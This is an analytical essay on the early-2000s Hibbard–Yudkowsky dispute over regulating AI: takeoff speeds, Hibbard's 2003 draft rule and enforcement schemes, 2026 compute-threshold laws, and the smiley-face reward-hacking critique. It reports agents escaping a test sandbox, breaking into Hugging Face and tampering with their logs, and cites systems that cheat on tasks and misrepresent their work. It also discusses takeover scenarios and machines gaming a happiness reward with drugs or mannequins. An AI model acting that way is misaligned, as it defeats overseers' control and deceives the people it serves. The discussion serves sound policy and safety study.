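It is hard for a regulator to know when an AI project is about to become dangerous. Fermi calculated that his reactor would become critical between layers 56 and 57, but no one could make such a calculation for AI. Without one, a regulator has to stop projects well short of the danger, including many that are harmless. Hibbard opposed such early interference. Regulation is therefore possible under a hard takeoff, but it has to come early and be rather crude.

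A takeoff of several years gives officials much more to do. Inspectors can test each new version, compare it with the previous one and order a pause if it behaves badly. Courts can hear expert witnesses, and perhaps an appeal. Legislators can correct a rule that proves foolish. A treaty would still be difficult unless governments had already started negotiating, and a mass movement of the kind Hibbard wanted could hardly start from nothing and win in that time.

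If AI arrives over decades, a society can regulate it much as it has regulated cars, by learning from accidents and changing the rules. But computing would also get cheaper in that time, until Yudkowsky's lone hacker could afford enough of it, and inspectors who began with a handful of owners would have to watch thousands. Hibbard hoped that safe AIs would by then be checking the others, so his plan for a soft takeoff works only if the first regulated AIs are both safe and more advanced than their rivals.

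### Funding against global politics

The final text of Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) also contains his most careful argument about political strategy. He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A worldwide ban fails if even a small group defects, and he called such plans unworkable. A law needs a majority of some large body, such as a legislature, the voters of a country or the members of the United Nations. A single project needs only enough will, talent and money for one specific task.

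Yudkowsky thought political movements sometimes succeed, but only with luck and after decades of work. He warned that history books concentrate on the few that had an effect. He wrote that anyone unwilling to give a whole life to such a movement should not bother, and that one life would not be enough. He considered a hundred million dollars hard to raise, but "vastly easier" to get than global political change. A few rich donors can fund a project without asking anyone else, whereas a movement has to defeat organised opponents and depends on events its members don't control.

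The comparison is fair on effort, but funding a plan doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Yudkowsky admitted that the single project faced a technical challenge "of extreme difficulty", since somebody had to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. A donor would want to compare the chances of success as well as the costs, but Yudkowsky gave no figures for either plan.

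He also set two conditions for accepting the political plan. The first powerful AI must be unable to cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs must be able to protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers could then learn from one another's successes, he wrote, and legislation might require them to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise them if their AIs caused damage. Such legislation would not prevent every mistake, but it might be enough. His tone had changed considerably since 2001, when he had objected that no law could guarantee a Friendly AI.

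He did not expect those conditions to hold. In one of his examples, two AIs are racing, and the leader works out how proteins fold three days before its rival. It then develops nanotechnology six hours before the rival does and can use it to shut the rival down. The leader can then protect everyone if it is Friendly, or kill everyone if it is not. Yudkowsky argued that whether a single AI can do this depends on what kinds of minds can be built, which no vote can change. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted that he had no confirmed theory for calculating the odds.

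He argued that even people who doubted the sharp jumps should prepare for them. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden leap should also stay Friendly through a slow rise, just as a bridge that can hold trucks can also hold cars. If no leap came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it works less well for politics because, by his own account, a movement needs decades. People who wait to see whether AI arrives slowly before starting one may use up the time a slow takeoff gave them.

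Yudkowsky had also softened his view of controls on supercomputers. He wrote that he would not argue for them or rely on them to prevent AI, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". But he would not spend much effort fighting them, since he did not expect the makers of a Friendly AI to need such machines. He could imagine rules that effectively controlled a small set of extremely expensive computers, but he thought every wristwatch and dishwasher already contained the raw materials for AI, and people lacked only the knowledge to use them.

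### The two forecasts in 2026

In his first critique, Hibbard expected the owners of five-billion-dollar computers to have the most powerful AIs. Two years later, he found it hard to imagine the Institute reaching true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Defense or the Japanese government. He was right about the kind of organization that would lead, but less so about which ones. Google is among the leaders in 2026, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote.

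*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The hundred million dollars in Yudkowsky's comparison is small next to that. His claim that dangerous AI could be built without large, visible installations also now looks wrong, because the leading companies depend on them. Regulators therefore have, at least for now, the few conspicuous owners that Hibbard expected.

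Yudkowsky did better with his warning that people might produce AI by brute force without understanding it. According to Chan and colleagues, today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents hacking tests to do in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and the incident is closer to the accidents Yudkowsky feared than to the selfish owners Hibbard feared.

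Hibbard's estimate of "decades" until the first intelligent machines was reasonable, but his reason for it has not held up. AI progress has relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations, so machines learned to discuss horses without touching or smelling one.

AI has so far improved gradually enough for people to watch. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours or days. This fits Hibbard's picture of a period in which people live alongside increasingly able machines, and it is more warning than Yudkowsky thought anyone should count on. But it doesn't test his forecast of what happens after the threshold, because the machines still need people to improve them. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level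 human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is a large increase for five months, but a hard takeoff by Yudkowsky's 2001 definition has not started.

Chan's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use a number, *r*, that works a little like the one for Fermi's reactor. It measures whether AI research done entirely by AI would add to the research workforce fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. An analysis of past data gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That is much slower than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001, but much faster than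 Hibbard's decades.

Several things could slow or prevent an explosion, but the evidence on them is thin. If experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of the largest AIs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and this delay may give people time to intervene, as delayed neutrons did for Fermi. But companies can improve a model after training it, so the delay may not last. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but newer systems are probably getting close.

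Others are less convinced that an explosion is coming. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects the main doubts, including diminishing returns, the difficulty of evaluating improvements and physical limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues on economic grounds that an explosion requires AI both to do a larger share of research tasks and to produce more research for each unit of computing. Both are needed because a company that automates more tasks has to spread the same computers over more work, and the slower of the two improvements sets the pace. There is still no agreed way to measure how far a company has automated its research, which makes it hard for either side to show that it is right.

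Outsiders may not see the change happen. Hibbard had expected whistle-blowers in a wealthy, open society to reveal the first intelligent machines before long. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest research systems internally first, so much automation could happen out of sight. They want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much of the research AI does and how quickly it is improving, and to prepare their other measures in advance. In 2003, Hibbard was willing to let regulation wait until some project achieved a breakthrough. If the estimates of *r* are roughly right, a government that waited until then to start writing rules might have only months to finish them.

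## The draft regulation of May 2003

Hibbard drafted a regulation in three days because Yudkowsky had challenged him to. On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky asked him to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard also had to believe that a safe singularity would become more likely if the government "attempted to enforce" the regulation. Yudkowsky said that no one who wanted AI regulation had yet met this challenge. He wrote that it was easy to call for "regulation", but that he had never heard anyone call for a specific one.

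The word "attempted" makes the challenge harder because Hibbard had to defend the rule's enforcement as well as its wording. A government might enforce a good rule badly, for example by catching only the honest projects.

This was a reasonable thing to ask of someone who had wanted public control of AI for two years. But the Institute's own plan had a similar problem, which Hibbard raised in the question he submitted before the Stanford summit in 2006. He asked how anyone would enforce the Institute's design "other than through government action", if the Institute did not mean to take over the world first.

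He answered the challenge on 29 May. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and he expected professionals to improve his ideas. His website later listed the message as a draft that the Institute had "requested", though the request had been a dare.

### The rule

The rule is one sentence, followed by definitions. It applies to any machine that learns and performs N or more mathematical operations a second. The designers must give such a machine "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the quantity it works to increase. To produce this value, experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky thought this requirement would be fatal, which is a separate issue from whether a government could enforce it.

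Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to allow ordinary heavy computing such as weather prediction, though he noted that most weather models don't learn and so would be exempt at any speed. He also wanted N to be low enough to exclude machines significantly more intelligent than people. He guessed, from the opinions of various experts, that N might be 10^15, or a million billion operations a second.

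According to *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), Kurzweil estimated that a machine would need 10^16 operations a second to equal a human, while others, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, gave figures a hundred to a thousand times lower. On Kurzweil's estimate, machines would reach N somewhat before they reached the human level, but on Moravec's, a machine could equal a human at 10^13 or 10^14 operations a second without coming under the rule at all. A middle figure is a strange choice for a safety limit, because on Hibbard's own view too high a limit could be disastrous, while one that is too low mostly creates paperwork.

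In 2003 the rule would not have applied to any existing machine. Hibbard gave the speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest, as 4×10^13 operations a second, and the threshold, N, was 25 times that speed. This fits his view that regulation should not interfere with the research of the time.

The speed limit also addresses an objection that Brian Atkins of the Institute raised in October 2000. He asked whether officials would "watch every line of code" that hackers around the world wrote, even though strong encryption might hide it. Under Hibbard's rule, officials could ignore anyone whose machine was below the limit, and in 2003 every machine was.

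Hibbard thought that some learning programs might need more than N operations a second and still be in no danger of becoming intelligent. He called these "mundane" applications and wanted officials to exempt them one at a time, with inspections to check how their owners used them. For example, a telephone company that trained a system at twice N to predict faults in its network would apply for an exemption, and inspectors would make sure that it was not using the system for anything else. If the company and the officials disagreed, a court would decide after hearing lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses.

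A court could settle much of this with ordinary evidence, since an engineer can measure a machine's speed. The definition of learning is less satisfactory. Hibbard wrote that a system learns if its responses to inputs change over time. Taken literally, this includes a bank's database, which gives a different balance after each deposit. The exemptions could cover such cases, but there might be very many of them.

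The requirement about values is harder to check than speed, but much more definite than the words "valid" and "good" in the Institute's guidelines. An inspector could find the part of the program that produces the reinforcement value and test whether it recognises happy people. Officials could therefore enforce the requirement, at least for machines built the way Hibbard expected.

In his long message of 26 May, Hibbard considered the objection that some designs do not rely on reinforcement values. He replied that reinforcement learning is the essence of intelligence, and that designs which look different still aim to learn behaviour that satisfies some value. Even if this is true, when a company says its machine has no reinforcement value, an inspector has to find one in the program, and a theory about the human brain would give her little help in finding it.

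The rule could be awkward to apply to today's language models. Developers first train them to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and only later reward them for particular behaviour. A strict judge might outlaw the whole method because predicting words is not human happiness, while a lenient judge might decide that prediction is not a reinforcement value, so the rule would not cover the first stage of training.

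The word "initial" leaves another gap, because a company could pass its inspection and later add a second goal, such as profit. A longer regulation could forbid this, and Hibbard expected a real one to be much longer.

Yudkowsky answered the draft within hours, mostly attacking its happiness requirement. He wrote that he was not given to trying to pass regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

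Yudkowsky's remark was a jab, but it somewhat undermines his challenge. A ban on one architecture is a specific regulation, and if that architecture always kills everyone, the ban would improve humanity's chances. Inspectors could enforce it by examining the same part of the program that Hibbard wanted inspected. Yudkowsky could still say that Congress would never pass that ban, or would get it wrong, but this objection to legislators does not show that nobody can write a suitable rule.

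### Two ways to enforce it

Hibbard called enforcement a hard problem. He thought it would be necessary only until the singularity, after which it would be a concern for AIs, which he hoped would be safe. He described two schemes and said that others of varying strictness were possible.

Under the strict scheme, only a government project could develop learning machines with a speed of N or more, except mundane ones. Hibbard compared this to the Manhattan Project and to the government's monopoly on nuclear weapons. Private companies could take part, and several teams could work on competing designs, as wartime physicists had worked on two types of bomb. He expected the project's huge resources to draw talented designers away from outlaw projects. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

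The choice of overseer is a weakness because the Academies are private bodies that advise the government and cannot order a government project to stop. Since nobody else could build such machines, the happiness requirement would in practice bind only the government, which would have to enforce it on itself.

To find illegal projects, the police would look for large amounts of computing power. Hibbard pointed out that although chips are widely available, few organizations own the factories that make them. A plan known as TCPA already aimed to use this concentration of ownership to put copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed it, but he thought a very similar plan could help control AI. Every chip above a certain speed would contain a device that detected when the chip was working in a large cluster on a "tightly coupled" problem, one in which the chips must constantly exchange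 results. The chip would then stop working unless it had an inspection certificate.

The government could also prohibit the open sale of these faster chips and reserve them for certified computing centres. Hibbard set the cut-off at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10^15, this gives a limit of 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second for each chip. He thought the higher figure was about as fast as chips would get before the technology behind Moore's law reached its limits. It would be plenty for processing pictures and sound, which he considered the main reason to have a fast chip close to the user. Most other computing was moving to central servers anyway. He acknowledged that the restriction would cause some distortion.

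Chips below the cut-off would contain no detector, so people could exceed the legal speed by combining enough of them. If M is 1,000, then 1,000 chips running just under the cut-off have a combined speed just under N, which is legal. But 2,000 of them would make a machine with nearly twice the legal speed, and none would shut down. Setting M at 10,000 makes this harder, because a violator needs more than 10,000 chips and space for them, but it also lowers the cut-off and brings more ordinary chips under control. The detectors therefore stop only people who use the fastest chips, and the police have to find other violators by other means.

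Hibbard also counted on informers. He argued that an ambitious project like creating AI is hard to carry out without many people knowing something about it, and that members of outlaw groups take bribes, quarrel, and turn one another in. The police could use such informers if they were not corrupt or lazy, which was one reason he wanted a strong public movement behind the law. The Manhattan Project offers some support, because Soviet intelligence had informers inside it. But it employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans still knew nothing about it until the bombing of Hiroshima. The argument is weaker for a team as small as the Institute's, which had two confirmed members in 2004.

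Treaties would extend the system to other countries. They would prohibit the military use of learning machines faster than N and create bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate regulation and inspection. Hibbard still held this view in 2006, when he compared treaties on intelligent weapons to those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The less strict scheme kept the government project but allowed it to license others. Inspectors would be part of each licensed project's design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied with the rule. The National Academies would also oversee these reviews.

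The licensing scheme looks better because inspectors who watched a design develop would understand it better than outsiders who saw only the finished version. It would also let private teams continue working, so the public would not have to rely entirely on the government's own project. The main danger is that inspectors who spend years beside the same designers may come to share their views. Even under this scheme, the Institute could have received a licence only by adopting the reinforcement value that Yudkowsky considered fatal.

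### Would it have worked?

Hibbard had answered several practical objections three days before he wrote the draft. The draft makes some of his answers stronger.

One objection was that officials could not understand AI designs. Hibbard replied that the government employed very clever people. This is a good answer with regard to inspectors, and the speed limit makes their work easier, because they need no theory of intelligence to recognise a machine that is too slow to matter. But in his reply to the draft, Yudkowsky's complaint was about Congress, which he wrote "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". If Congress chose the wrong reinforcement value, clever inspectors would make sure that every legal project used it. Hibbard's answer does not address this danger, and his draft increases it by requiring one design choice everywhere.

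Another objection was that regulation would slow honest projects and help dishonest ones. Hibbard replied that outlaws would lose more time by hiding, an argument that holds as long as dangerous AI needs a large and expensive computer. He thought there was an "overwhelming probability" that machine intelligence would first appear in a place like the Earth Simulator's building, although everyone liked "little garage-shop operations". But the strict scheme would close honest private projects rather than just slow them, and Hibbard had to assume that their best people would then agree to work for the government.

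He also considered an outlaw project that uses its AI to destroy the world with self-replicating nanotechnology. He agreed this was possible, but said someone might do the same without AI, using nanotechnology or engineered germs. He thought any increase in this risk from regulation would be smaller than the risk of unsafe AI without regulation.

Countries that refused to regulate were the most serious problem, and Hibbard's hope that richer democracies would win the race did little to address it. The draft proposed inspections under a treaty, but a country can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it. North Korea had expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hibbard's remark about chip factories suggests a better answer, since if only a few countries can make advanced chips,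 they can set conditions for selling them to everyone else. Hibbard made the remark only to explain how police might detect illegal projects. The Institute later made chips central to its own treaty proposals.

Hibbard ended his discussion of enforcement with three "wild cards" that could upset the plan.

- A new technology, such as quantum computing, lets anyone with $100 million build a computer that performs 10^30 operations a second. This is a million billion times N.
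- An AI project reaches human-level intelligence at only 10^11 operations a second. Hibbard used Goertzel's Novamente as his example.
- Saddam Hussein uses four truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 game consoles and hire brilliant AI designers, who create an unsafe singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The example of the consoles is fairly plausible. A PlayStation 2 could perform about 6×10^9 operations a second, so a million of them would together run at about six times N. Each console is far below even the lower cut-off for chips, so none would contain a detector. In 2010 the U.S. Air Force built a supercomputer largely out of 1,760 PlayStation 3s that ran at about 5×10^14 operations a second, or half of N. In Hibbard's story, the police would instead have to notice the money, the shipment of a million consoles or the disappearance of the designers.

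The Novamente example is a more serious problem for the plan. If a human-level AI needed 10^11 operations a second, it would run on a single chip at or below either cut-off, and its owner would need no cluster, certificate or exemption. Every part of the enforcement plan except the informers depends on this being impossible.

Hibbard conceded that no plan could meet every contingency, and said that governments usually fail to predict events even when they work hard at it. He also warned that a fast-growing AI that did not immediately eliminate human governments might frighten them into a "national security war over AI". He concluded that strategy would have to be adaptable, but the draft did not specify who could change N or how often.

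### The numbers in 2026

Hibbard's limits for chips are now far too low. The table compares them with some real machines.

| Machine or limit | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 (2000) | 6×10^9 |
| Hibbard's limit for one chip (N/M) | 10^11 to 10^12 |
| iPhone 15 Pro (2023), neural-network part of the chip | 3.5×10^13 |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 4×10^13 |
| Hibbard's limit for a learning machine (N) | 10^15 |
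| Nvidia B200 AI chip (2024) | about 2×10^15 |

The phone is 35 times faster than the higher limit for a chip and 350 times faster than the lower one, so the ban on open sales would apply to it. A single B200 exceeds N and is at least 2,000 times faster than the chips that Hibbard thought might mark the end of Moore's law.

These figures are not perfectly comparable, because an operation on short, imprecise numbers is easier than one on long, precise ones. Supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit numbers, and AI chips mostly use shorter ones. A B200 performs about 4×10^13 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the same as the Earth Simulator and well below N. Hibbard wrote only "mathematical operations", so lawyers could argue about whether his rule covers the fastest AI chips. A real regulation would have to specify the type of number.

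Choosing a different M would not solve the problem. Lowering M to 10 would raise the limit for a chip to 10^14 and make the phone legal, but about 30 phone chips would be enough to reach N. If a single AI chip already exceeds N, the government has to raise N itself, and Hibbard had chosen that number to keep machines from becoming much more intelligent than people.

Speed is not a very good measure of intelligence. The first supercomputer to pass 10^15 floating-point operations per second was IBM's Roadrunner in 2008. The U.S. government used it largely to simulate nuclear weapons, and it was not intelligent in any interesting sense. Hibbard's rule would have exempted it if its programs didn't learn. But many learning programs that run on a B200 are no more dangerous than Roadrunner was, and officials would have to grant them thousands of exemptions.

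Most laws that use a computing threshold now count the total operations used to train an AI, usually 10^25 or 10^26, instead of the speed of the machine. A machine running at exactly N, Hibbard's limit, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Finishing in 100 days requires more than 10^19 operations a second, over 11,000 times N. Any company that passes the modern threshold within a reasonable time therefore has a machine far above Hibbard's limit.

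A university laboratory with one B200 would come under Hibbard's rule as soon as it ran a learning program, even though the chip would perform less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations in a whole year.

The two kinds of limit also apply at different times. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, stops its learning and copies it onto a small computer. Hibbard's rule would have covered the training, but it would not cover the copy, which neither learns nor runs at N. A law based on total training still applies to the model, because copying it doesn't change how much computation went into training it. However, a chip can in principle measure its speed and shut itself down, while an official who wants to know the total must trust or check the company's records.

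Falling costs are a problem for both. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less.

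These are the costs of running an AI, not of training it, so they bear more directly on Hibbard's rule than on the modern ones. Part of the fall comes from cheaper computing rather than from needing fewer operations. But if the number of operations did fall 13-fold each year, an ability that needed a machine at N would fit on a single chip at 10^11, the lower of Hibbard's limits, in a little over three and a half years. His Novamente wild card would then come true one ability at a time.

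### Laws with computing thresholds

By 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that, like Hibbard's draft, use the amount of computing to decide which AI projects need special rules. There is no evidence that any of the legislators took the idea from him. The laws probably resemble his draft because computing is one of the few things about an AI that officials can measure before they understand it.

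The EU's AI Act is closest to Hibbard's draft in how it treats mistakes. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This classifies it as a model with "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks. But a developer can contest the classification by showing that the model does not present such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Hibbard's telephone company would have made much the same argument to get its exemption. Unlike Hibbard's draft, the Act also lets the Commission put a model below the threshold into this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which gives some protection against an AI that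 needs surprisingly little computing.

The Commission must also change the thresholds when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve, so that they "reflect the state of the art". Hibbard wanted this kind of adaptability but did not write it into his rule. Such changes could tighten or loosen regulation. If the Commission keeps raising the number to follow the largest models, it may exempt models that are just as capable as the ones that worried it a few years earlier.

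California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, counts later adjustments to a model as well as the original training. It applies to a developer from the moment it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois use the same basic plan with some additions.

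| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement a large developer must file to operate | None | From 2027, renewed every two years | From 2027, renewed every year |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | From 2028 |

None of these states tells a developer what its AI should value. A court doesn't have to understand the AI's mind to decide whether a company published a document, filed a report within 72 hours or lied. These laws therefore meet the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge, because they are specific and enforceable without writing any theory of safe AI into law. Whether they meet the second half is much less certain, because each company writes its own framework, and a company with a weak one may find it easier to comply than a company that made serious promises.

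New York's law looks the most like a licence. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of the model. A developer that doesn't file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. The penalty for failing to report an incident is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

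The history of this law also has a small parallel to Yudkowsky's challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She later signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law and that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to JD Supra, the earlier version also covered some smaller models that developers train on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended definition omits them, which simplifies the law but removes a rule aimed at models that can become highly capable with little computing of their own.

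Illinois has gone furthest towards outside inspection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026 and that California and New York require no such audit. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier California draft with yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

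Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models and must see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the parts of documents that the developer withholds from the public. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy of the report with any permitted redactions.

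Hibbard's inspectors would have had a much stronger position than an Illinois auditor has. They would have worked inside the design team, and the designers would have had to convince them that the design was acceptable. In Illinois, the company pays the auditor, who visits once a year and checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, including following its own framework. If the framework is bad, the auditor can recommend improvements but cannot stop the project.

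Hibbard wanted the police to recruit informers through bribes and feuds. California and Illinois also rely on insiders, but more gently. They forbid developers to punish certain employees who report serious dangers, and they require large developers to give those employees a way to report anonymously within the company. These protections are probably more useful against a legitimate company than against a gang of outlaws, whose members have more to fear than losing their jobs.

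The state laws leave out two cases that were important in 2003. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they do little about the military AI that Hibbard wanted treaties to prohibit. Their revenue test would also exempt a nonprofit with as little revenue as the Institute from most of the duties, even if it trained a model above the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose serious risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

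None of these laws controls the chips themselves, but the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Those restrictions use the concentration of chip-making roughly as Hibbard's remark about factories suggests. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of checking their location before companies export them. Exporters would also have to report chips that ended up in unauthorized places.

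The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and is much milder than Hibbard's device. A location check can show that a chip sold to a company in one country is now in another, but not what the chip is computing. The bill as introduced also did not make chips stop working in large uncertified clusters, so a company that kept its chips where it had promised could still use them to train any AI it liked.

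## Was the value the rule required safe?

Hibbard's draft would have required every powerful learning machine to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, whereas the computing laws of 2025 and 2026 let developers decide what their AIs should value. If human happiness was the wrong choice, every project that followed the law would still have had to use it.

### How the machine would learn

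Hibbard had sketched the design in his 2001 column. Trainers would show a fairly simple program many examples of people and tell it which ones were happy. The program would adjust itself until its answers matched the trainers', and would then have to judge people it had never seen. Computer scientists call such a program a classifier.

A more intelligent machine would then use the classifier's output as its reinforcement value. When people looked happier, it would become more likely to repeat whatever it had just done. It would also learn a model of the world, so that it could predict how its actions today would affect how people looked next year. Hibbard explained to Durant Schoon in May 2003 that happiness signals to a person that something good has happened, while for the machine the good thing is observing people's happiness.

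A machine like this tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + γ³h₃ + …

Here h is the happiness score for each year, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard (2004) wanted powerful machines to weight the long term heavily, so that they would not give people brief pleasure that led to misery later.

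Suppose a drug gives a woman a score of 10 for one year and 1 for the next nine, while a good job and close friends give her 5 in all ten years. With γ at 0.5, the machine chooses the drug, which has a total of about 11 against 10. With γ at 0.9, it chooses the job and friends, which have a total of about 33 against 16. But if the drug never wears off and keeps her score at 10, the machine chooses it at any value of γ, so Hibbard's safeguard works only against pleasures that fade.

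He had already warned in a 2001 column that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. To prevent this, he proposed in 2004 that people still be counted after they died, at the lowest possible score.

### Drugs and mannequins

On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imaginary drug that produces bliss, or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's definition just as well as happy people. Even one quintillion mannequins, a billion billion, would outnumber the people then alive by more than a hundred million to one. If the machine added up all the happiness it detected, it could never reach as high a total by looking after people.

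Yudkowsky also thought nobody would notice the fault in time. He called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill". A weak machine can't build the mannequins, so it has to please real people. It would keep doing so until it had the power to replace them, or as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Inspectors might see years of kind and helpful behaviour.

Yudkowsky took the draft as evidence for his view of legislatures. He wrote that the known bugs of democracy would lead to "predictable kills" when applied to the singularity, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one. His view was understandable. Hibbard was intelligent, meant well and had thought about the subject for years. His rule was specific, and a legislature might well like it, since few voters would oppose a rule promoting happiness and inspectors could test the classifier. But if the required value was fatal,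 enforcing the rule well would make matters worse.

The demonstration is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound. Hibbard's proposal was one man's first draft, and a critic pointed out a serious fault in it within hours. Legislatures publish bills partly to get such criticism. But criticism helps only if the drafters accept it, and Hibbard did not.

Hibbard replied the next morning that Yudkowsky was describing a machine that merely reacts to a stimulus, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, predicts the long-term effects of its behaviour. It would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, shelter, exercise, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and that abuse, loneliness, hunger and drug addiction make them unhappy. It would then act on this knowledge.

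Hibbard's main example was a baby, who at first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns about the world, it connects these with a much richer set of values about her. Hibbard expected this to happen in any truly intelligent AI. He also said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that this did "not for a second" suggest drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

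Both examples show that a person can start from simple signals and develop a deep attachment, but not that the signals are enough to produce it. Babies have many other drives, and they will often accept a rubber dummy in place of the breast. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife and took her voice as a sign of how she was. If he had cared only about the sound, the tape recorder would have been a more reliable source of it than she was.

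Schoon had asked about this two weeks earlier, when he worried that a machine might fill people with microscopic "bliss-bots". He wanted to know why a machine's simple values would develop in the right way and for the right reasons. Hibbard answered that only the machine's base values could determine what "right" meant. That is true, but it doesn't help Hibbard, because if the machine's base value is the classifier's score, the mannequins count as right by that standard.

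Hibbard's other reply to Yudkowsky was better. He wrote that the same argument works against any grounded definition of values, meaning one that connects a value to something a machine can observe. He thought the Institute had avoided the problem only by leaving its supergoal undefined. The Institute would have to define it eventually, because a computer cannot carry out an undefined goal. But that need for a definition does not make the happiness measure safe. If every measurable value fails in this way, that is a good reason not to write any of them into law.

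In 2005 Hibbard returned to the example of the mannequins, which other critics had changed to smiling dolls. He called it absurd to assume that people could recognise one another more accurately than a superintelligent machine. In his critique of collective volition that December, he also accused the Institute of inconsistency. In its text, the Institute derided machines like his for filling the universe with smiley faces, but described its own system as recognising human screams. He complained that the Institute had not explained how its system could recognise emotions reliably when others could not.

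This is a fair point about recognition, but safety depends on how the machine uses the signal. A machine that treats a scream as evidence that someone is in trouble has a reason to check whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker, while one whose goal is to increase the number of smiles has no reason to check whose they are.

### The smiley faces and the tanks

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on his draft chapter about AI and global risk. In it, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with such pictures. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique by Richard Loosemore, quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky imagines this happening once the AI has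 its own nanotechnology.

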